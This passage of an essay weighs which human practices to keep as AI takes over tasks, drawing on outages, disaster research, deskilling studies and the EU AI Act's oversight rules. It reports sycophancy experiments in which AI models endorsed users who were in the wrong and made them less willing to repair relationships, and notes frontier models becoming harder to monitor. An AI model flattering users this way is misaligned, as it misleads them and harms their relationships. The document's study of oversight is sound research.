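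Disapproval is a poor guide to which practices are worth keeping. If buyers came to despise Dana's calls, that would be unfair to her, but her town would function just as well. A practice that everyone admires, like checking on an elderly neighbor, could fade, and that would do much more harm.

### Five tests

These questions help to pick out the practices that a community would miss.

1. Would people need the practice if the AI channel failed?
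2. Would so many people lose the channel at once that they couldn't cover for each other?
3. Do people who don't use the channel depend on others keeping the practice up?
4. How long would it take to rebuild?
5. Does the AI version supply the same thing?

Non-users need a separate question because other people's choices can hurt them, as happened to the Indian villagers who never took a loan. Rebuilding time matters because people don't need to keep up a practice they could relearn in an afternoon. If the AI version leaves something out, people lose that part even when the AI works perfectly.

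Dana's calls do badly on these tests. If every agent on Marketplace stopped working, she and her buyer could wait a day to arrange the pickup, and both would still know how to talk on the phone.

### How AI services have failed so far

Most outages are short. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to September 3, 2026, totaling 22.5 hours, or about an hour each. People can wait an hour for most of what they delegate, so outages this short justify keeping only the practices that can't wait.

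On September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, while SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing center in Memphis. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common, but that all three services going down together is unusual.

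If each service failed independently 22 times a year, for an hour each time, all three would be down together roughly once every 2,400 years, or once every 135 years if every failure fell within a 40-hour working week. The other two services may fail more often than ChatGPT, which would shorten these intervals. Still, the failures seem likely to be linked. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but SpaceXAI apologized to "compute partners" affected by its outage, and people locked out of one service may overload another. Accounts with three AI companies are therefore less of a backup than they appear.

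Governments can also shut off a channel. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) explains, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful model. Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign nationals from its other customers, so it disabled both models for everyone. By July 1, Fable 5 was widely available again, but Newsday reports that Mythos 5 came back only for selected American organizations.

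Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among companies that had been using Mythos to look for security flaws. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. But the ban was a weak test of dependence on AI. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available (statement quoted in Willison, 2026), so customers could switch to slightly older models instead of working without AI.

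Italy had a longer interruption in 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Three studies of programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, disagree about the effects:

- *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds a fall in software releases, followed by a quick recovery.
- *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work. Less experienced programmers became *more* productive.
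- *Beyond Code* (2025) finds that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced programmers had no significant change.

The ban began only four months after ChatGPT's launch, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about people who have relied on AI for years. The results are also about code and don't show whether programmers asked each other for help.

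In a much smaller study that did look at this, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users of language models in South Korea work without them for four days. Participants thought they would burden people by asking for help. One was afraid of seeming like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions that are easy to look up. Another would rather switch from ChatGPT to Grok than ask a person, but switching would not have helped on the morning of September 3.

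Some participants ended up asking people, and two found them more helpful than AI. Others put tasks off until the study was over or accepted rougher work, such as imperfect English in messages to a professor. The study lasted only four days, and the researchers had selected people who depended heavily on AI. The results suggest that some people will go back to asking each other fairly soon if they still have someone to ask.

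Participants also felt social pressure to use AI. One used to consider it cheating, but now thought that anyone who didn't use it was "the only one losing out". As with the parents of teenagers, this pressure seems to come more from a fear of falling behind than from disapproval.

### What carried people through disasters

Disasters are a better source of evidence than AI outages about which practices a community can't do without, because no AI outage has yet lasted long enough to show this. Many disasters also cut off power and phone service, which would disable most people's agents.

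The political scientist Daniel Aldrich moved to New Orleans with his family six weeks before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In Northeastern University's *Social capital and community resilience*, he recalls that a neighbor who knew the Gulf Coast warned them to leave. He later compared recovery in four disaster-hit communities, and in *Building resilience* (2012) he argues that the depth of people's social ties explains the differences better than the size of the disaster or the amount of government aid. Another study, described by WCDRR, a United Nations conference on disaster risk, covered more than 130 communities struck by the 2011 tsunami in Tohoku, Japan. Death rates were lower where people had more trust and better ties, although trusting communities may differ from others in ways that also save lives.

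It helps to look at what social ties provide. *The Primacy of Social Capital for Community Resilience*, from the UNC School of Government, quotes a list by Aldrich and Michelle Meyer that includes information, financial help, child care and emotional support. AI could replace some of these more easily than others. An agent could probably have told Aldrich's family to leave New Orleans, as long as it was working and they believed it, but it couldn't have looked after their children.

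Strong ties can also hinder recovery from a disaster. In a guide published by the risk-governance organization IRGC (2018), Aldrich and colleagues describe how opposition to temporary housing slowed recovery throughout New Orleans after Katrina. Residents who know each other well can organize to keep outsiders away as well as to help their neighbors. They add that ties weaken the longer people stay away from home, and mention jazz musicians who moved to Chicago and never returned.

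The most disputed evidence comes from Chicago, where a heat wave in July 1995 killed more than 700 people, most of them old and poor. In *Dying Alone*, the sociologist Eric Klinenberg (2001) attributes the toll partly to the growing number of people who lived alone. In his best-known argument, he compares neighborhoods. According to *Theorizing disaster communitas*, North Lawndale had ten times the death rate of neighboring South Lawndale. Both were poor, but North Lawndale had lost its industry, many of its shops and much of its population, while South Lawndale's streets were busy.

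North Lawndale was also mostly Black and South Lawndale mostly Latino, so something other than street life could explain the gap. A second pair, Englewood and Auburn Gresham, avoids that problem. Both were 99% African American, with similar proportions of elderly residents (Middleton and Samanani, 2022, *Whose city?*). CNU's *Safety and community* gives death rates of 33 per 100,000 in Englewood and 3 per 100,000 in Auburn Gresham, where small businesses still drew old people out of their homes.

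Those rates are less reliable than they seem because they are based on few deaths. Each neighborhood had roughly 50,000 to 60,000 residents, so the rates represent about 16 deaths in one and 2 in the other. Pairs of neighborhoods chosen to illustrate a contrast also tend to exaggerate it. Another sociologist, Mitchell Duneier, objected in 2006 that a difference between neighborhoods doesn't show that the particular people who died were isolated. Klinenberg rejected the criticism.

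Browning, Feinberg and colleagues (2006) tested the explanation more systematically in *Neighborhood Social Processes, Physical Conditions, and Disaster-Related Mortality*, using a survey of Chicago neighborhoods and death rates from the heat wave and from similar July weeks in other years. More people died in the heat wave where shops and other businesses had declined, as Klinenberg's account predicts. But neither the amount of contact between neighbors nor collective efficacy (roughly, how much residents trust each other and are willing to act together) made a detectable difference. Collective efficacy was associated with lower mortality in ordinary July weeks.

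This supports Klinenberg's argument about busy streets more than the idea that friendly neighbors saved lives. An old woman who lived near a shop may have had a reason to go out and somewhere cool to sit, even if she knew nobody there. Or the survey may have missed the effect of friendship, because a neighborhood can be sociable on average while a few residents see no one.

If shops matter this much, buying groceries in person may do more for resilience than it seems to. One customer who orders everything through an agent does no harm, but a few hundred could force the shop to close, and the old woman would lose it even if she had never used an agent.

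More recent studies give isolation a larger role. *Insights from a workshop on climate-resilience in health systems* cites South Korean research on older men in densely populated areas. For each one-percentile drop in social gatherings, their risk of dying in a heat wave rose by 2% (95% interval 0.5% to 3.4%).

*The Effectiveness of Intervening on Social Isolation to Reduce Mortality* compares city areas with and without a program to reduce isolation among the elderly. In each of the five years studied, deaths rose during heat waves in both, but rose less where the program operated. After adjusting for heat, neighborhood income and winter mortality, excess mortality in the program areas was an estimated 0.44 times the level elsewhere (interval 0.32 to 0.60). The study wasn't randomized, so the program may not account for the whole difference. It is still the most practical evidence here because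 it concerns a deliberate intervention. It also suggests that an organized service can replace part of what neighbors do for each other, so losing the informal practice needn't be disastrous if someone funds the service.

### When the difficulty is part of the point

An AI system may write a better apology than its user could without providing the same evidence of the user's understanding and care. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) explains this with the idea of a mental proof, an observable action that gives others good evidence of what is in someone's mind. A detailed apology is evidence that the offender understands what went wrong and whom it hurt, and the effort of writing it is evidence that the offender cares about the relationship.

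Suppose forgiveness is worth 10 units of time and discomfort to someone who values a friendship and 3 to someone who doesn't much care. If a thoughtful apology takes 5 units, only the first person will make one, so the injured friend can tell them apart. If AI cuts that to 1, both will apologize, and the friend can't tell from the apology who cares. If AI only fixes the spelling and the apology still takes 4, only the first person will apologize, so the friend can still tell them apart.

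Experiments on recipients mostly fit this account. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three scenario studies about a conflict at work. Participants found apologies less authentic when the sender had chosen to use AI tools, and were less willing to forgive. Admitting to the AI use didn't help, but using only one of the three available tools did no harm. *The harder the words, the more sincere the 'sorry'* (Young, 2025) describes Shiri Lev-Ari's finding that apologies seem more sincere if they contain longer words, which take more effort to say.

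Other evidence on light use is less reassuring. University of Kent researchers found that people thought less of someone who used AI for personal messages, even when that person finished the job alone and was honest about it. Either way, the penalty for using AI currently protects the unaided apology, but only when recipients suspect that AI was involved, which they rarely do unprompted.

Asking a favor is difficult in a different way, because the other person may refuse, and the asker will owe something afterwards. The Korean participants mostly avoided asking when they could. So with favors, people not asking at all is probably a bigger danger than AI writing the request.

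AI advice could do the most harm in quarrels. In *ASIDE* (2026), a small study of couples, 13 of the 20 young adults had used AI tools after a conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a dispute and other users had judged them to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

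The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which tended to endorse whatever the user had done, or a non-sycophantic one. After eight rounds, people who had used the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment with imaginary conflicts, willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28%. People also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more likely to want to use that chatbot again. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches the same conclusion.

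These experiments compare two kinds of AI, so they don't show how either compares with a loyal friend who also takes your side, or with no advice at all. They are strong evidence against flattery, but not against AI help in general. Newer models may flatter people less than the 2025 models did.

Some AI help seems to strengthen the unaided skill. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports a trial in which 968 Americans practiced supporting someone in trouble. The researchers randomly assigned them to get personal feedback from an AI coach, a training video, both or neither. Practice with the AI's feedback improved people's own empathic communication, but the session took only about 20 minutes, so the trial can't show whether the improvement lasts. Huq and colleagues also found that AI suggestions designed to build common ground helped groups stay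 positive as their members' opinions became more varied, though the AI was still present in that study.

Some people would send no message at all without AI help, so for them an assisted message doesn't displace an unassisted one. In *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026), the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan describes people with social anxiety who finally asked someone on a date because an AI model had helped them write the message. Vasan also sees people so dependent on AI-written replies that they feel like strangers in their own relationships. Another doctor in the article, Karthik Sarma, says researchers haven't yet measured how outsourcing social tasks affects relationships.

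About half of the users interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said AI had little or no effect on their relationships, while the other half said it really helped. One participant who saw little change still appreciated that it made her "less harsh".

The most useful distinction is probably between rehearsing a hard conversation and avoiding it. In Oman Observer's *Students are skipping the hardest part of growing up*, Clay Shirky of New York University mentions students who cheated in a course and then had AI write their apologies. He also describes a teenager who used AI to practice telling a friend something difficult without sounding rude. She still had to face her friend, and may have been better at it next time. Even so, rehearsing with AI could become a habit that leads people to ask each other for advice less often. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026)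 finds that talking to an AI about emotions shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose to talk to it.

### Scoring four practices

Suppose a town wants to decide which of four practices to protect. The table scores each practice from 0 to 3 on the five tests, and a higher score means a stronger case for keeping it. The scores are my rough judgments, and a different town might reasonably choose others.

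| Practice | Needed if AI fails | Many lose AI at once | Non-users depend on it | Slow to rebuild | AI version falls short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on neighbors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Informal lending | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Apologizing in person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Routine thank-you notes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Checking on neighbors scores highest because a heat wave or storm could disable the AI system that phones old people just when they most need a visit. An automated call could notice that someone isn't answering, which is why the last score is 2, but it couldn't carry water upstairs. Lending gets a 3 for rebuilding because ties in Hyderabad were still weaker two years after the microfinance loans stopped. It gets only a 1 in the next column because money from an app buys the same groceries, although a neighbor may be more patient about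 repayment. (In a payment outage, lending also depends on someone having cash.)

An apology scores low on need in an emergency, because it can usually wait until tomorrow, but high on how much the AI version leaves out. A routine thank-you note mostly confirms that a parcel arrived, so the AI version leaves out little. A PsyPost article reports a psychological downside for people who let AI write their heartfelt messages. That is a reason for individuals to write their own notes, but it has little to do with whether a town can recover from a flood.

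The totals give all five tests equal weight, but readers can change the weights. A town mainly worried about everyday relationships might triple the weight of what the AI version leaves out. One that expects long disruptions might triple the weight of rebuilding time.

| Practice | Equal weights | AI version's shortcomings count triple | Rebuilding time counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on neighbors | 13 | 17 | 17 |
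| Informal lending | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Apologizing in person | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Routine thank-you notes | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Apologizing overtakes lending once the AI version's shortcomings count more than 2.5 times as much as each of the other tests. If rebuilding time counts triple, lending ties for first place. The thank-you notes come last in every column, and no other weights would move them up, because they don't beat any other practice on any test. Results like this, which don't depend on the weights, are the safest to act on. Where the order does depend on them, the town has to argue about what it is trying to protect.

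The scores also depend on the place. Lending might score a 1 for non-users in a suburb where everyone has a credit card. Several people should score the practices separately before comparing results, including some who don't use AI, since they are the most likely to know who depends on a practice.

Adding up scores can also mislead. A handwritten love letter might score 3 for what the AI version leaves out and 0 for everything else. If that test had enough weight, the letter would outrank lending, even though the town could manage well without love letters. A simple safeguard is to drop any practice that scores 0 on both emergencies and non-users, whatever its total.

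Finally, a high score is a reason to protect a practice only if the practice is declining and protecting it is worth the effort. Apologizing without AI may need little protection while the use penalty lasts. Visiting an old neighbor on a hot day takes only five minutes, but none of the studies above measured whether AI is making such visits rarer. The town could start by asking its oldest residents who last knocked on their door, then ask again a year later.

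## How to choose the practices that matter for human oversight

It is hard to tell whether the people who are supposed to check an AI system are still able to, because while the system works well, their approvals look the same whether or not they understood what they were approving. It is easier to find out whether neighbors still visit each other, because we can ask them.

Suppose Marketplace's fraud filter suspends Dana because she replies late and makes typos. Her appeal goes to Omar, a reviewer, who sees the filter's verdict, an AI summary of her conversations and a button to reinstate her. Omar needs four things to do more than agree with the filter, and an unassisted practice helps maintain each one.

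- Skill: he must be able to tell an honest seller from a scammer without the filter's verdict. Deciding some cases by hand keeps him able to.
- Independent information: the summary may leave out something important. He can find out by talking directly to Dana and her buyers.
- Colleagues to compare notes with: they may notice what he missed, especially if they confer without an AI summary in front of them.
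- Standing to object: he must be able to dissent from the filter without colleagues thinking him backward.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that overseers can intervene only if they understand when to act and have the power to do so. Giving people responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control. One person doesn't have to do everything. In the paper's framework, some people correct individual decisions, while developers watch for trends and compliance officers enforce the rules.

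The four needs also show which practices oversight doesn't require. For example, Omar could let AI write all his emails to colleagues about lunch without making Dana's appeal any less safe.

### Why watching a machine doesn't maintain the skill to check it

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators can lose their skills when their work is automated. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then expect those operators to take over when the automation fails. By then, experienced operators who have only been monitoring may be out of practice, yet they need more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

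Classroom training doesn't solve this, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have that experience.

Watching is also hard to do well. Even highly motivated people lose attention within about half an hour when they watch a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Omar would have the same difficulty if he spent his days approving verdicts that were nearly always correct.

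Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely intervene.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates an organization that decides how much practice is worth paying for. With a mediocre AI checker, the organization keeps up all its routine practice and catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much better checker, the organization stops practicing altogether and catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but 21.5% when it first fails. It gives up practice even though it bears the full cost of every error and foresees the loss of skill, because practice prevents so few errors while the better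 checker is working.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known field evidence of such a loss. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The system turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

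The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI system arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which wasn't significantly different from the rate before AI.

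Other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colon cancer screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations as before. Doctors may have rushed, but this can't be checked because nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The decline was largest at the centers with the highest initial rates, so part of it could be a return to normal after a few lucky months. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats results like this last one as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

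Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the drop. About 47% of the examinations in the second period were still unaided, and their number had fallen by less than a fifth. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience would hardly forget how to spot a growth with that much practice. If AI did cause the drop, it probably changed how closely they looked. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. More unaided cases might do little to restore that motivation and focus.

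A later trial found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
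|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The difference between the first and last columns was not statistically significant in either group. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a drop of about five percentage points, so it doesn't refute the Polish study. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), an observational study of 4,712 matched patients at one center, also found no decline in doctors' unaided detection over three years. AI was available in half of that center's examination rooms.

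These studies don't establish whether AI has made experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. In a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents, Budzyń's team wrote that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. None of the studies followed doctors who used AI in every case for years, which is closer to what many reviewers will do.

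### Learning with and without AI

Using AI may cause experienced workers to lose a skill and prevent trainees from ever acquiring it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments on this and finds both positive and negative effects.

In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high school students practiced mathematics. During practice, students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better than a group without AI, but they did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did 127% better during practice and had no detectable loss on the exam. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library scored 17% lower on a quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. Barcaui found that unrestricted chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise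 test 45 days later.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test they took without AI right afterwards, and about three-quarters of the gain remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the rules on the first test reduced the gain from 0.27 standard deviations to as little as 0.15, depending on how Contractor and Reyes identified the rule-breakers.

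What people ask the AI to do probably explains much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found that students who mainly asked for explanations kept their gains in test scores, while those who had the AI write for them lost their gains in essay quality once they no longer had it. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and about the same for people who never had AI. These participants chose how to use the AI, but the groups had done equally well on a test beforehand.

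Other evidence is weaker but compatible with this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles improved somewhat less when AI help was cheap than when they had none, though the difference could easily be due to chance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on elite competition rosters, who may have been using AI to practice harder.

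The safest reading is that new reviewers need to judge cases without AI more than veterans do. A trainee could judge each case first and then ask the AI to explain any difference between its judgment and hers. Her employer can't use the quality of her AI-assisted decisions to tell whether she is learning, because those decisions may be excellent even if she isn't.

### Information and colleagues outside the system

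Skill is of limited use to someone who has only the system's account of a case. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond anyone's control. She mentioned a proposal to connect the most important displays directly to the plant, so that operators could still see them if the computer failed. Omar can do the equivalent by phoning Dana or reading her messages instead of the summary.

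To estimate how much this helps, suppose the summary omits the decisive fact in 20% of wrongful suspensions, and a reviewer who has all the facts still misses 30% of wrongful suspensions. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

| Who looks at the case | Wrongful suspensions missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with the summary | 44% |
| Two reviewers with the summary | 27% |
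| Ten reviewers with the summary | 20% |
| Two reviewers, one of whom also phones the seller | 13% |

One phone call is a better check than eight more colleagues reading the same summary, because those colleagues all have the same blind spot. A second AI model may have it too. Gan and Gan warn that a reviewer and a model can both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

Calls take time, so they make most sense when the person affected disputes the facts or when the decision would be hard to reverse. Conferring takes less time, and it works best if each reviewer writes down a view before hearing the others'. The case for both practices rests mostly on reasoning like this, and the evidence for them is thinner than the evidence on skill. Conferring may also fade even if no one objects to the practice, since people who use AI privately seem more reluctant to bother a colleague.

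### What an objection costs the person who makes it

Omar may know that a suspension is wrong and still say nothing. Suppose he gains *G* in reputation if he objects and turns out to be right, and loses *C* if he turns out to be wrong. Objecting is worthwhile for him if the chance that the filter is wrong exceeds

*C* / (*G* + *C*).

If *G* is 6 and *C* is 2, he will speak up whenever he thinks there is more than a 25% chance of an error. If his colleagues come to see second-guessing the filter as backward, and *C*, the penalty for a mistaken objection, rises to 14, the threshold rises to 70%. He would then stay silent about some suspensions he thinks are probably wrong. His silence could also add to pluralistic ignorance among his colleagues.

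So far, though, the experiments show people relying too little on AI advice when others are watching. Almog's Upwork workers followed it less when an evaluator could see how often they did. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) found the same effect when the evaluator's opinion had no bearing on pay. In it, 220 Americans categorized 50 blurred images, seeing an AI recommendation after each first answer. Everyone then joined a short video call, and half knew in advance that the person on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. That half switched 4.5 percentage points less often and were 2.7 percentage points less accurate.

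These people were sorting images for strangers, and a reviewer who overrides a system her employer paid for and her colleagues trust may be in a different position. Mock jurors judged a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI finding more harshly than one who hadn't used AI. Almog also cites research suggesting that algorithmic recommendations can protect the reputations of judges who make visible mistakes, and a judge who overrides the algorithm gives up that protection.

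Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. When rules discourage manual work, people may keep practicing it in secret, but they can't easily use what they learn to challenge the system openly.

A fairer test would use a workplace where nearly everyone relies on AI. Researchers could plant errors in the AI's output, vary whether colleagues can see who objects, and count how many of the errors people report. For a rougher check, an employer can find out what happened to the last ten people who overrode the system, including those who were wrong.

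### What European law expects of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act relies on people like Omar to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override the output or stop the system, and staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

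Competence and authority correspond roughly to skill and standing. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could do the work if the AI were unavailable. A company could appoint an excellent recruiter to oversee its screening program and have her do nothing but approve the program's rankings for five years. She would keep her authority on paper, but her skill might fade and her colleagues might make it awkward for her to use that authority.

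Some older rules are more specific. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status, and pass an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. But rules and advice about practice can fail if nobody records how much people practice. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, and three years later an auditor found that the regulator could not determine how often they did.

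An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Employers could use the delay to test how well their staff judge cases unaided, because they won't be able to measure that earlier ability once AI has taken over the work.

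### When the AI is the better reviewer

Holding back a good system just to keep people in practice would be a mistake. *Colorectal Cancer*, a medical review, cites a 2025 analysis of 28 randomized trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 20% and cut the rate of missed adenomas by 55%. The benefit may be smaller where doctors are already very good. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, AI didn't significantly raise the detection rate, and most of the extra adenomas were tiny, but junior doctors benefited.

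Even in Gan and Gan's simulation, the organization that gave up practice missed fewer errors over the long run than the one with the mediocre checker (8.8% compared with 15.0%), although it missed far more during interruptions. Human overrides can also do harm. Almog cites a study of bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

People also can't check everything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

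All this supports using AI for most of the work while keeping some people able to do it without AI. A reviewer who is worse than the AI can be valuable if he makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI checker catches 950 of 1,000 wrongful suspensions and Omar, working alone, catches 800. If he catches half of the 50 that the AI misses, using both cuts the misses to 25. If he misses the same 50, he adds nothing while the AI works and is useful only as a backup. An employer can test this by mixing the AI's known failures with ordinary cases and having him review them without seeing the AI's verdicts.

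A backup isn't always necessary either. If Marketplace could stop suspending sellers for a day without much harm, it wouldn't need anyone to take over from the filter during a short outage. Unaided skill matters most when the work can't wait, or when the system may be failing unnoticed.

### How many cases a month should a reviewer do unaided?

Gan and Gan's method can turn this into a calculation. An employer first decides how well Omar should do without AI. Suppose he should reinstate 80% of wrongly suspended sellers while mistakenly reinstating no more than 10% of scammers. His ability to tell them apart is

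*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The target requires a *d′* of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Gan and Gan measure skill in units of *d′* squared, because independent sources of evidence then add up. The target is 4.51 units. If an untrained person would score 0.25, Omar needs a skill *K* of about 4.26.

Let *q* be the share of his skill that survives a month without practice, and *g* the skill he gains from each unaided case. He stays at the target if the number of cases per month is

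*n* = (1 − *q*) × *K* / *g*.

If he loses 5% a month and each case adds 0.01, he needs about 21 cases. With no practice, he would catch 71% of wrongful suspensions after six months, 62% after a year and 48% after two years. The 5% and 0.01 are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Skill lost per month | Each case adds 0.005 | Each case adds 0.01 | Each case adds 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
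| 2% | 17 cases | 9 cases | 4 cases |
| 5% | 43 cases | 21 cases | 11 cases |
| 10% | 85 cases | 43 cases | 21 cases |

If only 2% of suspensions are wrongful, 21 random cases a month would include a wrongful one about every two or three months, and Omar would learn little about spotting them. About half of his practice cases should therefore be past suspensions known to have been wrong. He also needs to learn the true outcome of each case, because if he learned only what the filter had decided, he would be practicing agreement with it. For live cases, he can record his own judgment before seeing the AI's, so that no seller is worse off because he was practicing.

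If an unaided case takes 20 minutes instead of 5, and reviewing the outcome takes another 5, then 21 cases take seven extra hours a month. That is a little over 4% of a 160-hour month, and it costs $280 at $40 an hour. Across the table, the cost ranges from about $50 to over $1,100 per reviewer, so finding out which numbers are right is worthwhile.

An employer could randomly assign reviewers to 5, 20 or 40 unaided cases a month for six months and compare their scores. The practice cases can double as the test. Ten reviewers doing 21 cases each produce about 200 results a month, split between wrongful and justified suspensions. If the team catches 80% of the wrongful ones, its true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a collapse, but too wide to reveal one month's decline. A single reviewer would need almost ten months to produce as many results. A team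 average can also hide someone who is doing badly.

A low score could mean that reviewers have lost the skill or that they no longer pay attention, as may have happened in Poland. Offering a bonus for accuracy on some cases would help distinguish the two. If scores recover at once, the reviewers don't need more practice.

The employer can also lower the requirement. If it would accept reinstating 20% of scammers during an outage instead of 10%, Omar would need a skill of only 2.58, and 13 cases a month would maintain it. New reviewers would need more practice than that to reach the standard, and the employer can't wait for an emergency to train them. In Gan and Gan's example, skill falls by 10% per period, and new training first helps in the fourth period after a failure. A team that must stay above a given level until then has to start 37% above it, unless its work during the failure keeps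 it in practice.

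## How to keep chosen practices alive, and how such efforts fail

Suppose a town has used the five tests to choose visits to elderly neighbors as a practice to keep, and Marketplace has decided that Omar must stay able to judge suspensions without the filter. Their options range from a leaflet to a legal ban. It makes sense to start with the easiest measures that fit the cause of the decline.

### Telling people what others think

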